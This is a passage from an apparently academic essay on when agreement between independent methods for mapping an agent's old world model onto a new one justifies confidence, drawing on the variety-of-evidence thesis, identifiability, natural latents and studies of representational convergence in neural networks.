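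In practice, errors seem to concentrate on particular wrong answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) collected language models' answers to reworded versions of the same questions. When a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer typically accounted for two thirds to three quarters of the model's errors on the question. The figures come from repeated answers by single models, so they don't directly measure how separate methods err, but they suggest that it is optimistic to assume errors spread evenly over 23 wrong mappings.

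For more than two methods, people often convert the correlation into an effective number of methods, the number of independent ones that would carry as much information. The idea goes back at least to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who showed that dependent sources are together worth some smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that k methods each estimate the utility of the same new state, with errors of variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two. The error variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), a classical result that *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) applies to AI systems. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

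n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Cognitive Cells* (2026) notes that survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect and use it when they sample people in clusters. With five methods and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more methods of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for AI judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591, which made 30 estimates from different models worth 1.65 independent ones.

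The effective number describes how precise an average is, and it is a poor guide to how confident we should be in a unanimous answer. In the example with s = 0.2, going from two methods to ten raises the effective number from 1.7 to 3.6 but lowers that confidence from 0.83 to 0.61.

### Adding a weaker method

Choosing the least related method to avoid shared errors can produce more of them if that method is also less accurate. Suppose the first method is wrong 10% of the time. A second method with the same error rate, and an error correlation of 0.3 with the first, would fail together with it 3.7% of the time. A method with independent errors that is wrong 40% of the time would fail together with it 4% of the time.

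Combining answers by majority vote can be less accurate than using the best method alone. Suppose the question is only whether the goal state is new 4 or new 5, and one method answers correctly 90% of the time. If two independent methods that are each right 60% of the time are added, the majority vote is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker methods sometimes outvote the better one.

The same thing happens with averages. If two methods estimate a utility with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their average has a variance of 0.9. Adding a third method with unrelated errors that are typically three times as large raises the variance of the average to 1.4. The effective-number formula does not account for this, because it assumes that all the methods are equally accurate. Giving the third method a weight of about 9% lowers the variance to 0.82, but choosing that weight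 requires knowing how large each method's errors are.

Results from AI systems fit this picture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The vote's lower accuracy was partly due to misconceptions the models shared. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) attributes only about half of false agreement between models to correlation, so the accuracy of the individual models matters too.

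### The variety-of-evidence thesis

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. For mappings, this would mean that agreement from a different method is always stronger evidence than agreement from a related one. The thesis fails in some models of evidence, although the philosopher John Earman called it a "truism of scientific methodology".

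Bovens and Hartmann (2002) produced the first counterexamples of this kind in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, a scientist cannot tell whether an instrument is reliable. A reliable instrument's reports are always true, while an unreliable one gives a positive report at random, with probability a, regardless of the facts. The scientist has one positive report and can get a second from the same instrument or from an independent one that is equally likely to be reliable.

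In their worked example, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. Its testable consequence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a, the chance that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report, is also 0.2. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, whereas one from each of two instruments raises it only to 0.77.

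This happens because a random instrument would probably not have given two positive reports. Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability that it is reliable from 0.2 to 0.76, whereas one positive report from each of two instruments raises the probability for each to only 0.46. In general, the single instrument does better when (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than ½, where r is the probability that an instrument is reliable. That can happen only if an instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable.

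In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave as Bovens and Hartmann assume. Suppose an economist calculates a correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment, and a hidden common cause makes it misleading. Running the same command again will give the same number. On their assumptions, the second result could differ from the first, and getting the same result twice would be a reason to trust the calculation.

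Claveau's other example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected an unknown systematic error. Claveau argues that if the team had repeated the measurement with exactly the same equipment and got the same result, nobody would have been impressed, because the error would have repeated too.

He therefore assumes that an unreliable source is systematically biased, so that it always reports positively or always reports negatively, whatever the facts. The parameter *a* is now the probability that the bias is towards positive reports. The table applies both assumptions to Bovens and Hartmann's worked case.

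| Evidence | Unreliable sources answer at random | Unreliable sources are systematically biased |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Two from the same source | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Two from independent sources | 0.77 | 0.77 |

If a source is systematically biased, its second report has to match its first and so adds nothing. A report from an independent source is always better, as long as there is any chance that the sources are reliable.

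### Degrees of independence

Most real sources are only partly independent. Claveau mentions a second neutrino experiment, ICARUS, which used the same beam as OPERA but a different detector. To cover such cases, he introduces a number δ that runs from 0 for fully shared reliability to 1 for full independence. The probability that both sources are reliable is r^(1+δ), which falls from r to r² as δ rises from 0 to 1. He treats the two kinds of bias similarly.

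The thesis then fails in some cases, where making the sources slightly more independent makes two positive reports less convincing. In some of these cases, the second report even lowers the probability of the hypothesis, because it suggests that both sources are biased. But the thesis fails only when the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau suggests that one could keep the thesis and treat these cases as a warning against very weak sources.

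Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traces the failures to the way Claveau measures independence. Claveau's formulas give negative probabilities for some parameter values. For example, if sources have a 2.5% chance of being reliable and are otherwise 90% likely to be biased towards positive reports, and δ is 0.2, the probability that the first source is reliable and the second is positively biased is about −0.03%. Landes acknowledges that some failures don't involve negative probabilities, but he argues that these come from an odd choice of measure.

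He proposes a linear measure instead. The probability that both sources are reliable becomes (1 − λ)r + λr², where λ also runs from 0 to 1. In effect, the sources share everything on a fraction 1 − λ of occasions and are independent on the rest. With this measure, Claveau's failures disappear because more independence always means more confirmation in his model. Bovens and Hartmann's counterexamples still hold, because they compare full sharing with full independence and don't depend on how partial sharing is measured.

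In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes (2021) model less extreme sources. Their reliable sources sometimes make random errors. Their biased sources give positive reports too often but still respond somewhat to the facts, as a manufacturer-funded drug trial might. The thesis fails in this model too, but only when biased sources have a lower ratio of false positives to true positives than reliable ones.

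That range is narrow. Suppose a reliable trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, while a biased trial always detects a real effect. Repeating the same kind of trial is better only if biased trials report nonexistent effects between 5% and 6.25% of the time. If they do so more often, as seriously biased trials probably would, independent trials are better. Osimani and Landes conclude that the thesis holds in most realistic cases.

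### Testing different consequences

Evidence can also vary in what it tests. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, keep the systematically biased sources but let the two reports test either the same consequence of the hypothesis or different ones. The thesis can then fail even when the sources are probably reliable.

In one of their examples, a source has a 0.75 probability of being reliable, and the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. Each consequence has a probability of 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.79, and a second from the same source about the same consequence leaves it there. If the second positive report is instead about a different consequence, the probability falls to 0.67. Two such consequences would seldom both hold even if the hypothesis were true, so a source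 that reports both looks biased. The probability that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report, and to 0.67 after the report about a different consequence.

Testing a different consequence was worse in 28% of the possible combinations of values when both reports came from one source, and in 18% when the sources were independent. These figures aren't probabilities, since nobody knows how often each combination occurs in real research. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with many exceptions. They found further failures using Claveau's measure of partial independence. Landes's criticism applies to those failures, but not to the example or the two percentages, which compare only the extremes.

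Some formal work is critical of variety, but *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences*, by Fletcher, Landes and Poellinger, cites a voting-theory analysis by Remco Heesen and colleagues in which diverse methods give stronger support.

### Which model fits correspondence methods

Claveau's model fits most correspondence methods best, because a method that pairs states by their observations makes the same mistake every time it processes the same two world models, so running it again adds no evidence. With Landes's linear measure, the model also has the same structure as the example with 24 mappings, where the share s corresponds to 1 − λ. The main difference is that Claveau's sources only answer yes or no, so two sources biased towards "yes" automatically agree, whereas two biased correspondence methods agree only if their biases lead to the same wrong mapping.

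Bovens and Hartmann's model does suit the search step in methods that start from random values, such as de Blanc's. If several of his runs had returned the same mapping, that would have been some evidence that the search was working, since failed searches would probably have ended in different places. It would not have been evidence for or against the criterion that all the runs share.

Osimani and Landes's model may suit methods whose bias is only a tendency, such as one that tends to match ends with ends but doesn't when the transitions clearly disagree. Even in that model, the thesis holds unless the bias is mild. So in both models that plausibly describe a criterion, a second method with a different criterion is usually a better choice than a variant of the first, provided it is about equally accurate.

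Claveau and Grenier's result matters when someone uses one method to check several things a correct mapping should preserve, such as transitions, observations and distances. If correct mappings often fail checks like these, a mapping that passes all of them may have done so because the method passes almost anything.

### The missing numbers

All these calculations need error rates and correlations, which nobody knows without a reference mapping. In the example with 24 mappings, s would have to be below about 0.03 for agreement to justify 95% confidence. Someone who considers every value of s from 0 to 1 equally likely should be 70% confident. The confidence that agreement justifies therefore depends mostly on what people assume about s before they see any agreement.

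The same rate of agreement can justify very different levels of confidence. Suppose two methods agree on 49% of a large number of model pairs. If they are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the probability that an agreement is correct is 0.99. If each is right 60% of the time and they share a default on a fifth of the pairs, the probability is 0.83. If both follow an always-wrong default on 47% of the pairs and guess on the rest, almost none of their agreements are correct.

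*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents that can access the truth only through a shared representation. The pattern of their outputs stays the same however accurately that representation reflects the truth, so no statistic calculated from the outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Under these conditions, techniques for estimating error rates without a reference measure errors relative to the shared representation. For correspondence methods, that representation is the pair of world models.

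## When several mappings fit equally well

The calculations in the last section assumed that a method returns the correct mapping more often than any particular wrong one. This assumption can fail when the two world models are so symmetrical that several mappings fit them perfectly. A method then has to choose between them on grounds unrelated to which one is correct, so agreement between even fully independent methods may provide no evidence that the mapping is correct. Statisticians call an answer identifiable if the available evidence singles it out, perhaps up to a stated kind of transformation, such as a rotation.

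### Four rooms in a ring

Suppose an agent moves around a building with four identical rooms in a ring. It can go clockwise or anticlockwise, and its sensors give the same reading in every room. In the old model, the rooms are A, B, C and D in clockwise order, and the goal is to be in A. The new model describes the building in more detail, and its rooms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, also in clockwise order. Room 1 is the one the designers meant by A, but neither model contains this information.

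A mapping preserves the transitions if a clockwise step in the new model always corresponds to a clockwise step in the old one. Once room 1 has a counterpart, the others have to follow in order, so only four of the 24 one-to-one mappings, the rotations of the ring, preserve the transitions.

| New room | No turn (correct) | Quarter turn | Half turn | Three-quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
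| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |
| Room with the goal | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All four rotations also preserve the observations, since every room looks the same, but each rotation puts the goal in a different room. The agent's choice of mapping therefore matters here, unlike in the corridor, where all eight mappings that fitted the observations perfectly transferred the same utilities.

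Now suppose that two methods both find the four rotations and each picks one at random. They agree a quarter of the time. They both pick the correct rotation with a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the probability that an agreed mapping is correct is

(1/16) / (1/4) = 1/4.

Suppose four rotations fit equally well and each method picks one at random, so each has an error rate of 0.75. If two methods agree, the formula from the last section gives a 25% chance that their choice is correct, the same as before either method ran. The chance would still be 25% if a hundred such methods all chose the same rotation. Agreement adds no evidence here, even though the errors are independent, because each method is as likely to return any given wrong rotation as the correct one.

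Two methods that chose at random from all 24 mappings would agree about 4% of the time, so agreement 25% of the time suggests that both depend on the ring structure. But that structure doesn't determine where the goal is.

Many programs break ties by keeping the first of the best answers they find. Two methods that do this and list the mappings in the same order will always agree. But over many buildings where that order is unrelated to the goal, they will be right only a quarter of the time.

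A single distinguishing observation can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the only window is in room 3 of the new model and room C of the old one. Only one rotation maps room 3 to room C, so both methods return it, and it is correct. The window doesn't have to be in the goal room, because once one pair of rooms is matched, the transitions determine the other pairs. If rooms A and C both had windows, two rotations would remain.

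| Situation | Methods agree | Agreed mapping is correct |
|---|---|---|
| No window, independent random choice | 25% | 25% |
| No window, same listing order | 100% | 25% |
| Windows in two opposite rooms, independent random choice | 50% | 50% |
| One window | 100% | 100% |

The methods agree 100% of the time whether the shared listing order or the window is responsible, so the agreement rate can't distinguish between the two. Renumbering the rooms and running the methods again can. A mapping that depends on the window will stay with the same physical rooms, while one that depends on the listing order may move. Having each method report every mapping that ties for best would be even simpler.

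De Blanc wanted the mapping to depend only on structure, not on labels. In the ring without a window, no single rotation meets that requirement. The only mapping that does spreads each new room's probability evenly over all four old rooms. It gives every room a utility of 1/4, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. This at least reflects the models, which contain no information about which room to prefer.

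The window also has to mean the same thing in both models. If builders had moved it to another room in 10% of buildings before the agent learned its new model, the methods would still always agree but would be wrong together 10% of the time.

### Consistent representations and correct ones

Two programs with the same listing order always agree but are usually wrong. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between consistency and correctness for neural networks. A network turns each input x into a representation f_θ(x), a list of numbers that depends on the network's parameters θ. Training adjusts θ to minimise the average error. Several values of θ may do this equally well, and S is the set of all of them. H is a group of transformations that people are willing to ignore, such as rotations.

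Representations are statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same one each time. More exactly, they are nearly identifiable, up to H and an error of ε, if for any two settings θ and θ′ in S there is some h in H such that

‖f_θ − h∘f_θ′‖ ≤ ε.

They are structurally identifiable if retraining always recovers the hidden factors u(x) that produced the data. For every θ in S there must be some h in H such that

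‖h∘f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε.

In both cases the error is the largest over all inputs, apart from a set with probability zero. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability (with a somewhat larger ε), because two representations that are both close to u must be close to each other. The converse fails, since every training run could differ from u in the same way.

Nelson and colleagues prove statistical identifiability from fairly mild assumptions about the network. If its final outputs are identifiable, and the layers after the representation stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then the representation is nearly identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Independent component analysis (ICA), which rotates the axes until the values along them are as independent as possible, can remove most of the remaining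 ambiguity, leaving only the order and signs of the axes undetermined.

To infer correctness from consistency, we have to assume that the process that turned the hidden factors into data is smooth and reversible, and that it hardly distorts distances. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with images of a white square on a black background. As the square slides sideways, each small step changes the same number of pixels, so distances between images match distances between positions. If the square also changes size, the match is no longer exact, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one.

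Their theorem also requires that the network reconstruct its data perfectly and that the factors be independent and not normally distributed. Independent normal factors, once rescaled, form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so several mappings would fit equally well, as with the ring.

Nelson and colleagues tested the two properties separately. For consistency, they first trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits, and found that networks whose later layers distorted distances less learned more similar representations. They then compared larger networks that other people had trained. After the best possible rotation, two runs of the Pythia-160M language model still differed by an average of 15% of the diameter of the representation space, and two ResNet-18 image classifiers by 21%. Finding that rotation required matched inputs. ICA, which doesn't require them,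 achieved 25% of the rotation's improvement for the language models, 40% for the classifiers and nearly 60% for a pair of networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

Testing correctness required data with known factors, so Nelson and colleagues used four such image collections and measured how cleanly each learned number captured a single factor. The average score rose from 0.39 for an ordinary network to 0.65 with ICA. The best of three specialised methods scored 0.59, though all three did slightly better than ICA on photographs of a real robot. The result is a best case, because they used the true factors to choose the training settings.

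The last experiment used microscope images of cells, for which the true factors are unknown, so it could only test whether ICA helped with a later task. A classifier had to detect whether researchers had altered a particular gene, using images from laboratory plates it hadn't trained on. For the gene MTOR, ICA raised the classifier's score from 0.690 to 0.705 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), whereas a random rotation lowered it to 0.679. This small gain is useful to biologists, but it is only indirect evidence that the representation is correct.

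### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

The ring has too many perfect mappings because it is symmetrical. Allowing very complicated mappings can also produce too many. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how severe this problem can be in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a mapping between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. To test it, they run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce if the corresponding variable were swapped. The share of outputs that match measures how good the mapping is.

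Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be lined up with the layers in order.
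- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because an internal state that identifies the input contains enough information to compute the algorithm's variables. An unrestricted mapping can compute those variables itself, even if the network never does. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data.

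Experiments suggest that a flexible mapping can often match a network to an algorithm the network has not learned. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and has to name the recipient. Researchers compared Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters against a simple algorithm that uses the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the match was perfect on sentences not used to fit the mapping, even for untrained models with random parameters. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, flexible mappings reached over 80% agreement on untrained networks.

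Restricting the mapping to linear functions, such as rotations, makes the test meaningful again. On the names task, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training. On the equality task, however, linear mappings did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible mappings did well in every layer. The third layer may have contained the information in a non-linear form, or the flexible mapping may have computed it. A linear mapping may therefore miss real structure, but an unrestricted one can add structure that the network lacks, and there is no principled way to choose a point in between.

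A perfect fit between two world models is weak evidence for a mapping if the method could have fitted almost anything. Two teams with flexible methods might each fit the same wrong mapping perfectly. If both teams allow only linear mappings, they will have fewer candidates and will probably agree more often, but the shared restriction could explain their agreement. A sensible control is to run each method on a scrambled world model, as Sutter and colleagues ran theirs on untrained networks. If the fit is still perfect, then a perfect fit on the original pair is not evidence that the mapping is correct.

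### When a shared bias is correct

A shared preference can be a source of error, but it may also be the reason that methods work. Designers build in a preference for simple mappings, or for landmarks such as walls and windows, partly because methods with these preferences have done well and others have not. If the world is fairly smooth and full of landmarks, methods that share these preferences agree because the preferences fit the world. Replacing one of two such methods with one that ignores landmarks would make the pair more independent but less accurate. In the ring, both methods find the right room because they rely on the window.

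In the example with 24 mappings, two methods shared a default on a fifth of the pairs of models. The default was right 60% of the time, and agreement gave a confidence of 0.83. If the default had been right 95% of the time, the confidence would have been 0.97. So knowing that two methods share a bias isn't enough to dismiss their agreement. People also need to know how often the bias is right, and they can't learn that from the agreement itself.

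The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that theories with completely different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell take the optimistic view that different minds still mostly arrive at the same concepts. Their everyday evidence is that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples. So few examples can't rule out all the other possible meanings, so children must have narrowed them down before they hear the word, and in much the same way as the adults around them. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the human-interpretable concepts that researchers find inside neural networks.

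However, communication only requires speakers to have the same candidates in mind. It would work just as well if all human brains divided up the world in the same peculiar way. Showing that a shared concept comes from the world requires an argument that doesn't depend on who is doing the dividing.

### Natural latents

The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell about natural latents is the best argument of this kind. In symbols, agents A and B agree on the probabilities P(X₁, X₂) for two parts of the world, but explain them with different hidden variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Both variables satisfy a condition called mediation:

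P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Agent A can then be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever variable B uses, if and only if Λᴬ also satisfies redundancy:

Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

Once we fix the value of Λᴮ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both always equal Λᴬ, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they don't vary. So fixing Λᴮ also fixes Λᴬ. Conversely, suppose Λᴬ must be a function of whatever hidden variable B uses. B can use X₁ itself, since fixing X₁ trivially makes it independent of X₂. So Λᴬ must be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same argument, of X₂ alone.

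The charger in the corridor could meet these conditions. Suppose the agent's camera detects the charger's light, its microphone detects the charger's hum, and nothing else connects the two sensors' readings. Whether a charger is nearby is then a natural latent over the two sensors. Any new model that explains why the light and the hum occur together must contain enough information to tell whether the charger is there. But the theorem does not show that the charger is what the designers meant. In the ring without a window, the agent's position is not a natural latent over its sensor readings, because no reading determines it.

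Most real examples satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias. The more common side is nearly always the same in both, and knowing one batch leaves on average only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the other. So the theorem guarantees that any model that explains the connection between the batches almost determines which side is more common.

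Small violations of mediation or redundancy make the translation only slightly uncertain, but the guarantee can fail if the two models disagree even slightly about the observations. This is a limitation in an ontological crisis, because an agent has usually changed its model after some of the old predictions were wrong. However, the models need to agree only about the parts of the world that the variable connects, so the theorem may still apply to the temperature of a gas after the agent changes its model of atomic physics.

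If two variables are both natural latents over the same parts of the world, each determines the other. Two methods that find natural latents over those parts must therefore find the same variable, though they may label its values differently. Once the conditions for a natural latent are known to hold, a second method's agreement adds little except a check against calculation mistakes.

### Do trained networks converge?

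The theorem gives conditions under which concepts have to match, but it doesn't establish how often real systems meet them. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing neural networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks trained for different purposes on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested it on pairs of images and captions, using a vision model to represent the images and a language model to represent the captions. When the language model was more capable, the items it represented as similar more closely matched those the vision model represented as similar.

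Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, set out the theoretical argument behind this. Imagine a world made of separate events, where each kind of data records every event completely. Two events a and b then occur together equally often in pictures and in text. Their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than by chance, is therefore the same in both. Some training methods make the similarity between two representations approximate this number. With enough data and capacity, networks trained on pictures and on text would end up with the same representations up to a rotation. It is a neat argument, but real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Ramidi and Scharp object that plenty of texts and images don't record any event.

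They do accept that different systems share much of their structure, and they review a wide range of evidence for this. In a 2023 study by Kaarina Aho and colleagues, a simulated learner knew which pictures went with 21 words. It then had to match two new words to two new pictures, using only their similarities to the known ones, and was right about 80% of the time. With 83 known words, it was right about 90% of the time. Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues compared brain activity in humans and macaques looking at the same 92 images, and found related patterns of similarity. This result is especially interesting because macaques have not learned from human texts or photographs. Other results are much weaker. In a comparison of two language models with the brain activity of people listening to stories, the better model reached an average correlation of only 0.086.

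The first serious challenge to the claim of convergence concerned how researchers measure it. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment (CKA). The first counts how many of each item's k nearest neighbours are the same in both models. CKA compares the two models' similarities across all pairs of items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA rises with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance similarities can arise. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, and because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

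To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the score each time. They then rescaled the real score so that zero was the score only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. When the real score was the best match over all layers, they searched all the layers again for each shuffle. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images.

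| Measure | Correlation with language-model capability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (all similarities) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Overlap between neighbours hardly changed because its chance level is low for networks of any size. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about the distances between them. They see this as a weaker version of the original hypothesis, not a refutation, since models that agreed about all distances would also agree about neighbours.

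Other papers from 2026 differ on how to describe what remains. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses when researchers add many more images but count the same number of neighbours, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. In contrast, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported convergence in the minimum spanning tree (the shortest network of links connecting all the items), which seemed to show that some large-scale structure survives as well.

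Shi and colleagues argue that these studies conflict partly because some use stricter tests than others. An image's tenth-closest neighbour may be only roughly similar to it in a small collection but is nearly a duplicate in a huge one, so adding images makes the test harder. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed almost stable. They also found that about 88% of the tree links that two models shared connected an item to its closest neighbour, so comparing trees mostly repeats the neighbour test.

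They also question the correction of CKA. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute such drops to how the correction handles the best match over many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. They regard convergence in the overall geometry as an open question, which seems right given how much the result depends on a technical choice.

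Agreement about neighbours may be enough to transfer a goal that concerns a broad category, such as keeping dogs safe. It is less useful when the goal concerns one particular dog. Schnaus and colleagues had the same difficulty when their method found the right kind of scene but not the right picture.

Another objection is that similarity may come from how people build networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and shared data. The comparison proves that a high score requires no learning. It is less convincing about what causes the lower score, since training could remove the original similarity and create a new one that reflects more than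 shared architecture and data. The study also found that similarity was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, so similarity is not a reliable sign of competence.

Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical example of similarity that comes from training. They prove that, in a simple linear network, the training procedure determines whether separate runs agree on distances. Experiments on such networks confirmed their main predictions, but results from ordinary trained networks contradicted several of them, so it is unclear how much the proof explains in practice.

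### How much depends on the measure

These disputes would matter less if one measure of similarity were clearly the best. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items). Since nobody knows the true similarity of two representations, it used six tests where there is good reason to expect a particular result. Two check whether networks with more similar representations also have more similar answers or accuracy. Three use groups of networks trained differently, for example on correct or random labels, and check whether networks from the same group score as more similar. The last checks whether neighbouring layers of a network score as more similar than distant ones.

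No measure did well on every test. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a form of neighbour overlap that researchers seldom use, was best overall for images. Measures can also score very differently on the same test, such as telling apart networks trained on labels with different amounts of randomness, where a perfect score is 1.

| Measure | BERT, a language model | ResNet-18, an image model |
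|---|---|---|
| Aligned cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 |

On the language models, someone who used only Jaccard similarity could easily have missed a difference that aligned cosine similarity detects almost perfectly. How the data is prepared also matters. Two measures in the benchmark that differ only in whether they first rescale the representations scored 0.49 and 0.86 on the same language test.

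The benchmark assumes that networks with different training have different representations, but Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns. They also tested only the last layer before the output. The benchmark therefore can't establish which measure correctly detects convergence, but it shows that a claim of convergence deserves little confidence if it is based on one measure, or on several that researchers chose after seeing the results.

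This also affects correspondence methods that match geometry, because each has a built-in measure of similarity. If two methods use the same measure, they are likely to miss the same differences.

### Separating the world from the data

Suppose two networks share a lot of structure on every reasonable measure. They learned it from data, so the remaining question is whether they would still share it if the data had been collected differently. Ramidi and Scharp list several explanations for the similarity that don't involve the deep structure of reality. The training methods may impose a similar geometry on any data. People make photographs and recordings to suit human senses, using cameras that capture visible light, usually at eye level. And all the data come from one planet, with its particular gravity, light and living things.

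Ramidi and Scharp's best example is the word "dragon". In both English and Portuguese, its representation is close to those of the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. There are no dragons, so this shared structure must come from what people have written and drawn. Ramidi and Scharp think that networks in general are alike because they learned from things that humans made, and the patterns in those things reflect the world as humans experience it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity alone doesn't determine what a representation is about, and recommends looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks.

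The dragon example doesn't show that the rest of the structure is arbitrary. The words "dog" and "cat" may be close together because people write about dogs and cats in similar ways, but they do so largely because the animals are similar. An agent whose goal is about dogs can use a mapping that came through human culture, as long as the culture is reasonably accurate about dogs.

Retraining networks on the same data can't distinguish between these explanations, because it tests only consistency. Ramidi and Scharp suggest using a simulated world in which researchers know the true factors and can produce images, sounds and descriptions from them. Researchers could then compare each network directly with the factors, which is the structural test. They could also vary the world and the recording method separately by building two simulated worlds with different rules, recording each in two ways,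 and comparing networks that share only the world or only the recording method.

| Networks compared | If similarity comes from the world | If similarity comes from the recording method |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, different recordings | High | Low |
| Different worlds, same recording method | Low | High |

Comparing untrained networks of the same design would show how much similarity the architecture produces by itself. The similarity probably comes partly from the architecture and partly from training, and the proportions might differ between concepts.

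Outside a simulation, researchers have to look for data with as little in common as possible. Ramidi and Scharp propose comparing networks trained on material from very different languages and cultures, and comparing human data with recordings from other primates. Evidence from animals is encouraging for simple perception. *Convergence Without Understanding* notes that the early visual cortex of many mammals contains similar detectors for edges, which reflect regularities in natural images, but later processing differs greatly between species. Most goals people would want to give an agent depend on concepts from the later stages. Researchers could also measure similarity separately for real and fictional things. If representations of dragons matched across networks as closely as representations of dogs did, the match for dogs would be weaker evidence that the networks had learned about the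 animals themselves.

Even if two networks represented the world in the same way, the symmetry of the ring would leave several mappings that fit equally well. Suppose both represent the four rooms as the corners of a square. Their distances match perfectly under eight of the 24 possible pairings, the four rotations and their mirror images, and CKA gives all eight the maximum score. Requiring the window in room 3 to match leaves two pairings, the correct one and the mirror image that swaps rooms 2 and 4, and both put the goal in room 1.

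## The multitrait-multimethod test

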